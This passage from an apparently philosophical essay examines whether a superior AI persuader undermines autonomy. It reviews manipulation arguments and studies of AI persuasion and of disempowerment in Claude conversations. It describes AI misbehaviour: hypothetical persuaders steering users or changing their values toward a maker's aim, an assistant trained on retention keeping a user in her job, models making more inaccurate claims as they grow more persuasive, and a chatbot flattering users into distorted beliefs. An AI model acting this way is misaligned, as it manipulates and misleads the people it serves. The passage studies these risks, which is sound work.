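Elsewhere in the dissertation, Galley argues against some kinds of silence. In one example, David is travelling to give a lecture on vaccine misinformation when he meets Rebecca, a pregnant waitress who plans to refuse all vaccines for her child. He says nothing because he thinks she is incapable of weighing the evidence. Galley considers this paternalistic, and holds that people have a prima facie duty (one that other considerations can outweigh) not to give up on persuading others for that reason. Galley allows silence for other reasons, such as that Rebecca is busy or that the speaker doesn't know enough.

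A superior persuader could say that it keeps quiet because it distrusts its own power, not Mara's reasoning. That would be a better motive than David's. But it is hard to believe that a persuader is too strong for someone without also believing that she can't cope with it. The insult is milder than David's, since the persuader would think the same of everyone, but Mara might still conclude from its silence that she cannot handle an argument about her own career.

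### Whether these accounts are too weak

Stoljar's main objection is that people who have absorbed oppressive norms can often defend them with confidence. Benson's student, for example, spends a great deal of time and money on her appearance. She believes the fashion industry's standards properly apply to her, and she can justify her spending by those standards. She may want the beauty treatments because she thinks they will raise her self-worth. So she can regard herself as competent to answer for what she does, which is what Benson requires, and she may also be willing to respond to critics. If the persuader had worked on Mara since her teens, she might defend keeping a steady job just as articulately.

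In *Answerability*, Stoljar argues that answerability may be enough for moral responsibility but not for autonomy. On that view, others could fairly blame Mara for a reckless resignation she was ready to defend, even if she had not governed herself when she resigned.

Stoljar also thinks Westlund's condition may be too demanding for some people. A disposition to answer critics develops through education and open debate, and girls who are not allowed to go to school have little chance to acquire it. It is also unclear what the disposition achieves if nobody challenges the person who has it.

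Westlund replies that oppression can undermine both answerability and confidence. She suspects that this happens more often than people like to think, so her theory may exclude more cases than it seems to. She accepts that the remaining cases count as autonomous, because she thinks someone whom nobody has challenged differs importantly from someone who would not respond to a challenge. If the student would reconsider her standards when a friend questioned them, she is not in their grip, even if she got them from an oppressive industry. Westlund adds that most people hold some deep values that nobody has ever questioned, and that this alone doesn't make those values alien to them.

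Rocha still finds it strange to say that people whose values undermine their self-respect control their lives. He would count them as lacking autonomy. Critics worry that such views lead to paternalism, which Rocha would avoid by basing respect on the capability for autonomy. Bigsby has that capability, so others should reason with him and not brainwash him. If this approach works, a persuader could not claim a right to steer Mara because she had lost her autonomy, as long as she could regain it.

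Examples are unlikely to settle the disagreement. Khader observes that feminists' intuitions differ about a woman who, on reflection, endorses wifely submission. Some take her as evidence that traditional lives can be autonomous, and others as proof that any theory that counts her as autonomous is wrong. *Islamist Women's Agency and Relational Autonomy* notes that Oshana and Westlund reached conflicting conclusions about the same woman living under the Taliban.

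The objection about unchallenged values is harder to answer when the influence comes from a superior persuader. Westlund believes that most cultures are varied enough to give people some basis for criticism. That is plausible for a culture, where the student will sooner or later meet someone who doesn't care about fashion, but less plausible if Mara and everyone she talks to consult the same persuader. She would still be ready to rethink her values, but she would rarely have occasion to do so unless she heard from critics the persuader had not influenced, or the persuader told her what those critics would say.

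## Is deliberate steering different from ordinary social influence?

Mara got her caution about jobs from her parents, and her father got his from two years out of work. None of them planned for her to hesitate over this decision. Another woman, Nora, might be just as cautious and have the same beliefs, but only because a superior persuader decided years ago that she should and talked her into them. A defender of abstention who limits premise 1 to deliberate steering has to say that Mara governs herself and Nora does not, and explain why, when their beliefs are the same. But if relational theorists say that origins make no difference, they seem to have no grounds to object to what the persuader did to Nora.

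### The hypnotist and Mele's historical condition

Frankfurt's theory gives the same verdict on both women, because it considers only how a person's desires fit together when she acts. This leaves it open to the hypnotist objection. If a hypnotist gives a man a craving for hard work overnight, along with a wholehearted wish to be moved by it, the man passes Frankfurt's test in the morning. Graff (2025) generalises the objection in *The Right to One’s Own Reasons*. All of a person's attitudes might come from manipulation or oppressive socialisation, and then their agreement with one another would prove little. Because this version treats the two sources alike, it gives no reason to think deliberate steering is worse than a bad upbringing.

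Frankfurt accepted that a person who gets a new character from a manipulator is responsible for what she then does with it. He argued that everyone's character comes from circumstances nobody chooses. His reasoning is close to the argument from social formation, which can lead to the same conclusion if one ignores a person's history.

Alfred Mele thinks a person's autonomy depends partly on how she came to have her values. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), he imagines two philosophers. Ann works tirelessly because she has come to value philosophy above everything else, while Beth is just as talented but has other interests. Their dean hires brainwashers to give Beth Ann's values without her knowledge. Beth reflects on her new values and endorses them, but Mele thinks that she, unlike Ann, is not autonomous in this respect. Roughly, a value is not a person's own if it reached her by bypassing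 her capacities for controlling her mental life, she cannot in practice get rid of it, and she did not arrange the bypassing herself.

This condition helps to explain why most upbringing is innocent. A small child has few such capacities to bypass, and she usually grows up able to revise much of what she absorbed. But the condition concerns how a person acquired a value, whether or not anybody intended her to have it. Beth would fail it just as badly if a head injury had given her Ann's values. Nora may well pass it, because she thought about the persuader's facts and arguments and could perhaps still give up her caution if she met good enough reasons. Defenders of abstention can say that the persuader bypassed her judgement by choosing which facts she saw. That is plausible if it hid something that would have changed her mind, but not if it told her everything relevant and argued very well.

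### Danny, Manny and Professor Plum

Mele later devised a case that his own condition does not cover, because the intervention happens before the person has any capacities to bypass. Tierney and Glick, in *Desperately Seeking Sourcehood*, discuss a version of it by Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias. Danny lives in a deterministic universe, where earlier events and the laws of nature make each event certain. He finds a wallet containing $500 and its owner's identity card, thinks about returning it, and keeps the money. Manny lives exactly the same life, but a goddess, Diana, assembled the zygote that became him, having worked out which arrangement of atoms would lead to this theft thirty years later.

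Philosophers who think that determinism rules out free will argue that Manny is neither free nor morally responsible, and that nothing relevant separates him from Danny, so Danny isn't free or responsible either. Compatibilists, who think that free will and determinism can coexist, have two main replies. They can insist that Manny is free, which Michael McKenna calls the hard line, or take the soft line and look for a difference between the two men. McKenna prefers the hard line because opponents can usually rewrite the story to remove any proposed difference.

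Derk Pereboom describes four cases in which Professor Plum commits a murder for selfish reasons. In Case 1, neuroscientists directly manipulate Plum's brain as he reasons. In Case 2, they programme him at the start of his life. In Case 3, his family and community train him to reason selfishly when he is too young to resist. In Case 4, he is an ordinary man in a deterministic universe. Pereboom finds no relevant difference between one case and the next, and concludes that Plum doesn't deserve blame in any of them. A relational theorist could argue in reverse. If an ordinary upbringing leaves people able to govern themselves, and no step between the cases makes a difference, then people can govern themselves even while neuroscientists manipulate their brains. Few people will accept that conclusion, so one of the steps must make a difference.

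*Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin* describes two proposals. Fischer thinks the important step is between Case 1 and Case 2. In his view, the mechanism that produces Plum's action is not Plum's own when the control is direct and immediate, but Plum can be responsible if the designers acted only at the beginning of his life. Other philosophers think Plum is responsible only if nobody intentionally made him act as he did. Pereboom replies by replacing the neuroscientists with a machine that forms by chance and has the same effect on Plum. Anyone who still thinks Plum is not responsible cannot explain that judgment by the neuroscientists' intentions.

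All this concerns free will and responsibility, which are not the same as autonomy, and the manipulators have far more control than any real manipulator does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* calls what they do "global" manipulation and asks whether ordinary manipulation might do something similar on a smaller scale. Mara's persuader falls between the two because it tries to influence only one decision but can influence it much more than a human manipulator could.

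### Deery and Nahmias on the source of an act

Deery and Nahmias took the soft line in 2017, using a theory of causation called interventionism. Roughly, one thing causes another if an intervention on the first would change the second. By this standard, Danny's decision and Manny's decision both cause the thefts, since each man would have returned the wallet if he had decided to. But Deery and Nahmias distinguish an ordinary cause from the "causal source" of an act, which is the cause with the strongest "invariance" relation to it. One cause has a stronger relation than another if it does better in two respects:

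1. With the background conditions fixed, it predicts the outcome under a wider range of interventions on the cause.
2. It predicts the outcome across a wider range of changes in the background conditions.

Tierney and Glick call the first of these reliability and the second stability. Danny's decision to keep the money is fairly stable. He would have stolen it whatever the weather or the colour of the wallet, but not if a police officer had suddenly appeared. Manny's decision is equally stable, but Diana's is more stable because she wanted the theft to happen and would have planned around the police officer. Danny is therefore the source of his theft, while Diana is the source of Manny's. Deery and Nahmias hold that only the source of an act can be fully free and responsible in performing it.

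This would give defenders of abstention a badly needed way to distinguish steering from upbringing without requiring anyone to have formed herself. Mara's parents made her cautious, but she might have turned out bolder if her father had found work quickly or if she had had a reckless best friend. Her parents, unlike Nora's persuader, would not have made adjustments to preserve the result. Parents who stamp out every sign of rebellion are more like the persuader, and most people already think worse of them.

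Marius Usher objects that Diana acted thirty years too early to ensure anything, since she could do nothing about rain on the day. Tierney and Glick reply that if it were going to rain, she would have planned for it. A persuader needs much less foresight, because it can correct its guesses during the conversation. Deery and Nahmias later argue, in *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails*, that determinism does not make perfect prediction possible in a world with laws like ours. If they are right, Diana could not exist, but a persuader that corrects its guesses still could.

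### The boss, the assassin and the pothole

Tierney and Glick's main criticism is that reliability and stability can conflict. In their example, a mafia boss hires an assassin, who poisons the victim's dinner on a Thursday evening. The assassin's decision is more reliable, because she can choose among many methods and times, and each choice predicts how the murder will happen. The boss chooses only whether to hire someone and whom. But his decision is more stable, because his orders would keep the assassin at work if she caught a cold, and he could hire somebody else if she failed.

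If the source must do best in both respects, this murder has no source and nobody is responsible for it, which is absurd. Deery and Nahmias could instead say that doing best in either respect is enough. Both the boss and the assassin would then be responsible, as most people would expect. But Manny's decision is just as reliable as Diana's, so he would also be a source of his theft and would no longer differ from Danny.

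Giving one respect priority doesn't work well either. If reliability comes first, the assassin is responsible and the boss is not. If stability comes first, some guilty people escape blame. Suppose a distracted driver crashes at a pothole. He is to blame even if the pothole predicts the crash under a wider range of conditions than his distraction does. Tierney and Glick add a careful truck driver whose momentum made the crash much worse. She did nothing wrong, but her driving may also be more stably related to the crash than his distraction.

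The pothole and truck examples are less of a problem for a theory of autonomy. Blame depends partly on who did something wrong, which a measure of causal control cannot be expected to show. Stability can still be useful to someone who asks only how much a persuader controls Mara's decision.

A more serious difficulty arises if being a source comes in degrees. It sounds reasonable that the boss might then be more of a source than the assassin. But Tierney and Glick point out that Diana's being a stronger source does not make Manny a weaker one, because Manny's decision is related to his theft exactly as Danny's decision is to Danny's theft. Deery and Nahmias could stipulate that the shares must add up to one, but this would conflict with the common view that several people can each be fully responsible for what they do together. Similarly, a persuader's large influence on Mara's decision does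 not mean that her own influence on it is small. To find out how much the decision depends on her, one has to change something about her and see whether the decision changes.

### Two equally able persuaders

Two invented persuaders know the same amount about Mara and are equally good at changing her mind. Persuader A pursues its own aim, while Persuader B helps her apply her own values, whatever the company that made it would prefer. The figures, also invented, are her chances of leaving her job.

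| | Her values favour staying | Her values favour leaving |
|---|---|---|
| A wants her to leave | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| A wants her to stay | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| B, whatever its maker prefers | 0.10 | 0.90 |

With A, changing the persuader's aim changes Mara's chance of leaving by 0.80, whichever option her values favor, while changing her values changes it by only 0.05. With B, changing her values changes it by 0.80, and changing the maker's preference makes no difference. The asymmetry of influence between Mara and each persuader is the same, but her decision depends mainly on the persuader's aim with A and on her own values with B.

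If settling Mara's choice means making it depend mostly on what the persuader wants, then premise 2 is true of A but false of B, so a great asymmetry is not enough to make the premise true. A defender of the premise might reply that B also wants something, which is for Mara to act on her values. But that aim leaves the direction of the choice to Mara.

Suppose 1,000 people face Mara's decision, and half of them have values that favour leaving. After talking to A, about 525 of them do what their values favour, whether A wants them to leave or to stay. After talking to B, about 900 do. To compare these results with silence, suppose that without advice the chance of leaving is 0.25 for people whose values favour staying and 0.55 for the others, which averages out at Mara's original 0.40. Then about 650 would act in line with their values. On these figures, silence is better than A and much worse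 than B. (Acting in line with one's values is not the whole of self-government, of course, since a servant who guessed a person's wishes and carried them out could achieve the same match.)

The table doesn't settle whether A takes anything away from Mara when it wants what her values already favour. Suppose her values favour leaving, A wants her to leave, and it tells her exactly what B would have told her. She forms the same beliefs as she would have with B, and resigns. Her values do favour leaving, but with A her chance of leaving would have been 0.90 even if they had favoured staying.

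Frankfurt's best-known example, from 1969, suggests that Mara's decision may still be her own. A man decides to do something for his own reasons, while someone else stands by, ready to make him decide that way if he wavers. He doesn't waver, and the bystander does nothing. Most readers think the man is responsible for his action, although he could not have avoided it. If they are right, we can't tell whether a decision is someone's own just from what would have happened in other circumstances. Mara might govern herself in this conversation and still have good reason to object to dealing with A, because she would have escaped its power only by luck. Critics of unused power would also object to B for this reason if its maker could turn it into A overnight.

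### Persuaders that change what people value

The table treats Mara's values as fixed, but a persuader might change them. A third persuader, C, first gets people to value security or adventure, whichever favors the outcome its maker wants, and succeeds nine times in ten whatever they valued before. It then helps them apply their values exactly as B does. If the maker wants people to leave, their chance of leaving is 0.82 (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If the maker wants them to stay, it is 0.18. The maker's preference changes the chance of leaving by 0.64, and people's original values make no difference. But anyone who compared people's decisions with the values they held at the time would get the same figures as for B.

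One remedy is to use the values that people had before they met the persuader. This would expose C, but it would also count against any conversation in which somebody learned something about what matters. Graff holds that an autonomous person's decisions cohere with her commitments and life plans, which can change as she has new experiences. He also describes Susan Hurley's view that people have conflicting values and partly decide who they are by working out which matter most in which circumstances. If Mara is like this, then until she has thought about it, perhaps with help, there may be no fact about whether her values favour staying.

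A better remedy is to ask whether the change in Mara's values depended on what the maker wanted. Suppose B reminds her how happy she was living abroad, and she comes to care more about adventure. If B would have raised the subject whatever its maker preferred, nobody used her memories to steer her towards a chosen result. Her values can still change under this check. Christman's test could supplement it, though C might have influenced how she would feel about the process.

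But a change in values can be harmful even if no one steered it. A persuader with no preference about jobs could still leave Mara obsessed with other people's opinions of her, and so can a culture.

### Whether steering must destroy autonomy to be wrong

Some philosophers would say that Mara can remain autonomous even when A manipulates her. In a 2005 article on manipulation and seduction, Sarah Buss defended an undemanding account of self-government, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Her account depends on the difference between a healthy person and one who suffers from an "affliction" such as intense fear, depression or obsession. Carefully chosen statistics do not usually cause such an affliction, so by this standard A could use them to steer Mara without impairing her autonomy, unless doing so terrified her. Uma Narayan similarly counts a choice as autonomous if a normal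 adult makes it without serious cognitive or emotional impairment and without outright coercion.

Stoljar objects that such views leave out what oppressive conditions do to people who are not ill. The objection would also apply to Nora, since years of steering might have narrowed her outlook without making her ill. But an undemanding account avoids the risk of paternalism that comes with some more demanding ones.

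If Mara is still autonomous, A must wrong her in some other way. Greenspan argues that the problem with manipulation is that it sets up unfair terms of social exchange. This fits A, which knows what Mara fears and hopes for, while she doesn't even know what it wants. The terms would be unfair even if she did what she would have done anyway.

Manipulation may also be acceptable in some cases. In *Autonomy and Manipulation*, Aylsworth denies that calling an advertisement manipulative is enough to condemn it. He thinks advertisers may sometimes manipulate a person's desires if she accepts, or would accept, the manipulation. Mara might accept an assistant that used her fear of failure to stop her gambling, but object strongly if it used the same fear to keep her in her job.

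Kantians usually explain these wrongs in terms of autonomy. Martin and Strudler, in *Much Ado About Truth*, say that Barbara Herman, Christine Korsgaard, Thomas Hill and Onora O'Neill object to deception on some version of this ground. *Respectful Lying* (2016) argues that this explanation does not cover every case, because some lies to a generally competent person respect her autonomy.

Breakey (2023) argues in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* that someone can disrespect another person's autonomy even while arguing truthfully for a true conclusion. In his example, Anna and Bob are discussing abortion. Anna knows some facts about fetal development that would make Bob doubt her pro-choice position. She thinks they would mislead him, so she deliberately leaves them out. Her arguments are sound, she sincerely believes her conclusion, and Bob has no compelling reason to expect her to hide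 anything. Breakey calls this rational manipulation. Bob has not consented to it, and Anna manages what he knows when she should be reasoning with him. The tactic works only as long as he doesn't know about it.

This directly answers the question about identical beliefs. Bob might have reached the same belief by himself with all the evidence in front of him, but Anna would still have wronged him. Breakey's view is also compatible with Buss's undemanding account, because one person can fail to respect another's capacity for self-government without damaging it. So a defender of abstention who gives up premise 1 might use Breakey's view to explain why premise 3 still forbids what A does.

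But Breakey's argument does not support silence. Anna could avoid the wrong by telling Bob the facts and explaining why she thinks they are misleading. She would also have an excuse if, in a short discussion, she had time for only her most important points. A chatbot has plenty of time, so it could rarely use that excuse.

Breakey also makes an exception for salespeople and other open advocates, since listeners know to expect a one-sided case and can look for the other side elsewhere. A could meet that condition by announcing its goal. But if A were persuasive enough, it might still shift Mara's chance of leaving by about 0.80 after the announcement. Mara's consent to one-sided argument would then remove Breakey's objection, but her decision would still depend almost entirely on A.

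### Influence that nobody intends

Graff describes a system that falls between a culture and a deliberate manipulator. Alice is scrolling through Sharely, an invented social media site, when she sees several photographs of her friends at parties. She feels dissatisfied with her own life, clicks on an advertisement and buys concert tickets. The site's algorithm chose the photographs and the advertisement because people like her tend to click after such a sequence. Nobody at the company decided that Alice should go to a concert.

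Standard accounts of manipulation require an intention or at least a manipulative attitude, and Graff doubts that either can be found here. Philosophers disagree about whether a company can have intentions apart from those of its staff. Its employees may not have foreseen the harm that their separate decisions would cause, and whether an algorithm can have intentions is highly controversial. Graff considers a proposal by Jessica Pepp and her co-authors that an influence is manipulative only if its tendency to have a certain effect partly explains why it occurs, whether or not anyone intended that effect. Sharely's advertisement meets this condition, but a friend's invitation to the concert that happens to come when Alice is feeling insecure does not, because he would have invited her anyway. Graff thinks this is an improvement, but he notes that nobody may be able to explain why a complex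 algorithm did what it did.

Graff therefore compares the company to a negligent landlord, who wrongs his tenants if the building collapses on them, whatever he intended. He holds that online influence is wrong, other things being equal, if it predictably puts someone's autonomy at risk and the influencer could have refrained. He does not have to prove that Alice lost any autonomy, just as one can condemn a firm for exposing workers to asbestos before any of them falls ill. Despite the title of his article, his argument depends on this risk and not on a separate right to one's own reasons. He still thinks the influence is wrong because it threatens autonomy, but he drops the requirement that anyone intend the threat.

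For Graff, an autonomous person must be able to act for good reasons, and her decisions must cohere with her commitments. Alice had decided to spend her evenings learning French. One concert hardly matters, and each outing might be reasonable in itself, but if the site exploits her insecurity every evening, she may give up French and eventually stop thinking of herself as someone who cares about languages. The site would then have changed her values as C changes people's, but more slowly and without a maker who prefers concerts to French.

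Graff considers an objection, taken from Thomas Nys and Bart Engelen, that people often act irrationally without any algorithm. He replies that autonomy comes in degrees, and that social media exploit individual weaknesses in a way that everyday life does not. He gives too little evidence for the second claim. He cites a leaked Facebook document from 2017, according to which the company could tell when teenagers felt "stressed" or "useless", but Facebook denied using this information to target advertisements. Graff himself says that his examples are illustrative and do not show that the harm occurs.

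His argument nevertheless shows that the contrast between deliberate steering and social influence leaves out systems that steer people without anyone intending it. A company might reward Mara's assistant for keeping subscribers, and the assistant might learn that people in steady jobs cancel less often. It could then keep her in her job as effectively as A, though nobody had thought about her career. The fashion industry also adjusts to what sells, but more slowly and without knowing much about any one customer. These influences differ in how closely they follow a particular person and in whether they keep adjusting to reach a result that doesn't depend on her values. The difference is one of degree, and it can arise with or without a deliberate aim.

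### What would settle the question

Researchers could measure part of the difference between A, B and C. They could record people's values weeks before a real decision, then randomly assign them to a persuader with one aim, a persuader with the opposite aim, a persuader told to help them apply their own values, or no persuader. If the assigned aim predicted people's decisions much better than their earlier values did, the persuaders with aims would be acting like A. To detect C, the researchers would have to measure people's values again afterwards and check whether those values had moved towards the persuader's aim. A single conversation would not be enough to distinguish A from B, because Mara could have the same conversation with either.

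The results would not settle what to say about Nora if her persuader told her everything relevant and she would still listen to objections. We can test a view of her case by imagining that she met the same facts and arguments in the same order by chance. Someone who thinks this makes a difference should probably accept that deliberate steering is a wrong that one party does to another, as Greenspan and Breakey suggest, even if it leaves the victim's autonomy intact. Anyone who sees no difference will have to object to Nora's history on grounds that could apply equally to a social media feed or a narrow upbringing.

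Neither answer gives B a reason to stay silent. A better reason would be that nobody outside the company could tell whether its persuader was B or C. Whether outsiders could tell depends partly on how well researchers can make these measurements.

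## What experiments show about AI persuasion and people's capacity to judge

Researchers have measured how much an AI can sway people in one conversation, but no experiment has yet been able to distinguish persuader B from persuader C. The results bear on premise 2 because a persuader that determines people's choices has to sway them a great deal. There is less evidence on whether people can still judge for themselves during and after the conversation.

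### AI against expert human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held a total of 18,978 conversations. Most of the researchers work at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that supported the work.

In the first three experiments, each participant rated her agreement with one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100. She then exchanged text messages, typically for 14 minutes, with a person or an AI that argued for the position, and rated her agreement again. The researchers did not tell her whether she was talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. A persuader's effect is how many points higher its listeners' final agreement was than the control group's.

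In Study 1, AI competed against three groups: ordinary members of the public, the top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the ten issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and could win up to £1,000. Study 3 used 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations.

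| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI's own effect was about 13 points in every comparison. The researchers used six models from four companies, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

Forty-three of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching in Study 2. They practised against the AI and could see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards they used more facts, but their effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could have been chance, and the AI still led them by 4.1 points. The AI normally replied almost instantly with about 294 words, whereas the debaters had taken 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers then limited it to roughly the debaters'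 length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

Study 4 tested behaviour. After talking to Claude Opus 4.6, to one of 18 canvassers or to a control chatbot, 2,888 people decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised over £800,000 for the charity. They increased the average gift by 6.6p compared with the control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3p, more than three times as much. (In his newsletter on AI research, Clark, in *Import AI 462*, gives the AI's lead as 10.8p. That figure comes from the June version of the paper, and the researchers have since revised it to 14.7p.)

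### Beating a persuader and controlling a listener

An AI that is more persuasive than a champion debater may still move listeners only a little. Outperforming the debater doesn't give it control over what a listener concludes, the way a chess program that beats a champion controls how their game ends. Someone who would otherwise have finished with a score of 40 would, on average, finish at about 53 after talking to the AI and 48 after talking to a debater.

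The results look more dramatic for people who initially opposed the position. After talking to the AI, 48% of them supported it, compared with 24% to 34% in the human groups. But someone who moves from 45 to 55 counts as a convert, and more than half of the initial opponents still did not support the position after talking to the AI.

These numbers are hard to compare with Mara's because they measure how strongly people agree with a claim, while hers measure the chance that she will do something. Each persuader also argued for only one side, so the experiments do not show how far the same AI could have moved the same person in the other direction. If it could move people equally far in both directions, its range would be about 26 points, compared with about 17 for the debaters. Roughly speaking, 26 points is much closer to the range of Mara's friend (15 points in 100) than to that of her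 superior persuader (80).

The donation trial comes closest to testing a real choice, but even there the AI raised the average gift by only about a fifth of the money available. The share of people who gave anything was 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers. If a persuader "settles" a choice only when it depends mostly on what the persuader wants, none of these AIs settled the average listener's choice.

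The effects also faded. In September 2026, 2,782 people from the first three studies re-rated the positions they had discussed, typically ten months earlier. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. People from the donation trial received another £1 about four and a half months after their conversation, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they donated.

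This is reassuring about opinions, which people can keep revising, but less so about decisions that are hard to undo. If Mara resigned the day after a persuasive conversation, she would still be out of a job after its effect on her had worn off. A persuader that could choose when to raise the subject would not need a lasting effect to influence a decision like hers.

### What makes the AI persuasive

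Earlier experiments had suggested why an AI might be more persuasive than a skilled human. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. They compared eight persuasive strategies, several ways of training the models, and models of very different sizes, and measured effects in the same way as the later experiments.

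The most persuasive strategy was to give people facts and evidence. Models that followed it had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Some methods that psychologists recommend, such as appealing to the listener's own moral values, did worse than this basic instruction. On average, each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. Talking to a model was between 41% and 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written.

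Knowledge of the listener made surprisingly little difference. The researchers gave some models a person's initial opinion and her reasons for it, and trained others on details such as age and party. This added 0.4 points on average and never more than 1. The models' main advantage in these experiments was how much they could say, although much of the worry about a superior persuader concerns what it knows about the person it addresses. The results support Rosenberg's point that an AI can produce facts faster than anyone can check them more than they support his predictions about tailored tactics, but no model in these experiments had access to months of someone's private conversations.

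*Artificial Influence* (2023) predicted another advantage for AI, the ability to draft many replies and pick the most persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in 2025 by training a model to predict how much each reply would change a listener's mind and to choose from at least 12 drafts at every turn. This added 2.3 points to the effect of openly available models but only about 0.6 to the effect of the leading companies' models. The method made one small model at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, so it could help people without much money or computing power build persuasive AI.

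The 2026 experiments are consistent with this. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when the researchers slowed it down. Once they adjusted for the number of claims, no clear difference remained between AI and human persuaders. Slowing the AI also lowered listeners' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points each, roughly twice the drop in their sense that the AI understood them.

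### Whether listeners could judge what they heard

Whether an AI persuades people rationally by giving them facts depends on why more claims persuade more. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three explanations, which their data cannot separate. Each claim may add some weight to the case. A longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular listener. Or she may take its length as a sign that the case is strong. On the first two explanations she is responding to reasons, but on the third she has stopped assessing them, and a persuader could exploit that without saying anything false.

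The findings on accuracy suggest that listeners did not judge the claims very well. In the 2025 experiments, a web-searching model rated 81% of 466,769 claims as accurate, and professional fact-checkers largely agreed with its ratings on a sample of the claims. But accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 made accurate claims 62% of the time when it followed the facts-and-evidence strategy, compared with 78% under other strategies. The most persuasive combination of model, training and strategy had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, and about 30% of its claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

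The falsehoods do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Models pushed to produce more claims may have run short of true ones. If so, a rule requiring accuracy might reduce an honest persuader's influence only slightly.

Listeners in the 2026 experiments seldom noticed when a persuader's claims were inaccurate. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no connection with whether the listener thought the persuader had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one). Listeners' sense of having learned a lot was as closely associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. This counts against the view that an adult talking to a superior persuader is like someone at a lecture, who can assess a good deal of what she hears.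 If listeners had been able to assess these claims, the false ones should have worked less well.

But people may be just as bad at spotting falsehoods from other people. The experiments did not compare listeners' judgement before and after they met an AI, so they cannot show that the AI weakened it. Knowledge also seems to have given people some protection, which is weak evidence for the lecture comparison. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about an issue and 5.4 among those who knew more.

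Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, who found that conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories and that the effect was still present two months later. They also cite a 2026 preprint by Costello and others, who found that language models can also convince people to believe conspiracy theories. A defender of abstention can point out that what people end up believing after such conversations depends partly on which side the AI was told to argue. But an AI that kept silent would also fail to help the people who benefited from the first kind of conversation. An accuracy requirement would be better targeted, because it would hinder someone arguing for a false conspiracy theory more than someone arguing against it.

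### Disempowerment in real conversations

In all these experiments, researchers told the AI to persuade. People who use a chatbot at home usually want help with something, and the AI has no position to argue for. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harm in 1.5 million conversations people had with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, during one week in December 2025. The lead author worked at Anthropic, and the team used Claude to classify the conversations so nobody had to read them.

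They define a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about it are inaccurate, her value judgements are not true to her own values, or her actions do not fit those values. A transcript rarely shows what someone values, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. Examples of severe potential include an AI confirming a user's belief that the government is plotting against her, and a user letting the AI make many of her decisions.

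Severe cases were rare. The most common type, potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot that had 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe potential of any type appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1% of those about software. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm, and found that users had adopted distorted beliefs in about one conversation in 2,100 and had acted against their own values in about one in 5,600. These are probably underestimates, since someone who regrets taking the AI's advice may never return to say so.

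The AI talked few of these users out of their own views. It most often risked distorting a belief by enthusiastically agreeing with something the user already suspected, and it rarely invented facts. Users asked it whether a partner was manipulative or whether they were in the wrong, and hardly ever disputed the answer. Others had it write their romantic messages word for word. Premise 2 is about a persuader that overpowers its audience, but this AI's failing was closer to agreeing too readily. A gap in ability may have made people more willing to defer to it, but the AI did not need great persuasive skill to do harm.

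The study also shows why relying on a person's own endorsement is risky. Some users who had sent messages written by the AI said afterwards that "it wasn't me", which is the kind of alienation Christman's test is meant to detect. But most users who had adopted conspiracy theories went on believing them, and would pass any test based only on satisfaction. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average. A company that trains its chatbot to earn such ratings may therefore reward disempowering replies. But when the researchers tested one of the models that Anthropic trains to predict people's preferences, it did little to encourage or discourage them.

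Among the conversations that users rated, the share with disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether the chatbot had changed, its users had changed, or different users were leaving ratings.

Sharma and colleagues' definition of disempowerment limits what their work can show about whether people's capacities survive. They measure what happens to someone in a particular conversation, not what she can still do. In their example, a person asks an AI to write a public comment about a forest and gets one that misstates her view. By their definition she has been disempowered, even though she could have written the comment herself. Losing a skill counts as disempowerment only if the person needs it to see the world accurately or to act on her values. A user might therefore get excellent advice for years while the skills Meyers describes decline,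 and no single transcript would show it.

### Trust and reliance

Recent work has begun to separate relying on an AI's advice from agreeing with it. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, told 407 people in Britain about an invented city that needed flood barriers. Experts had recommended setting money aside for the project's risks. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then talked to an assistant, based on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. Afterwards, they answered both questions again.

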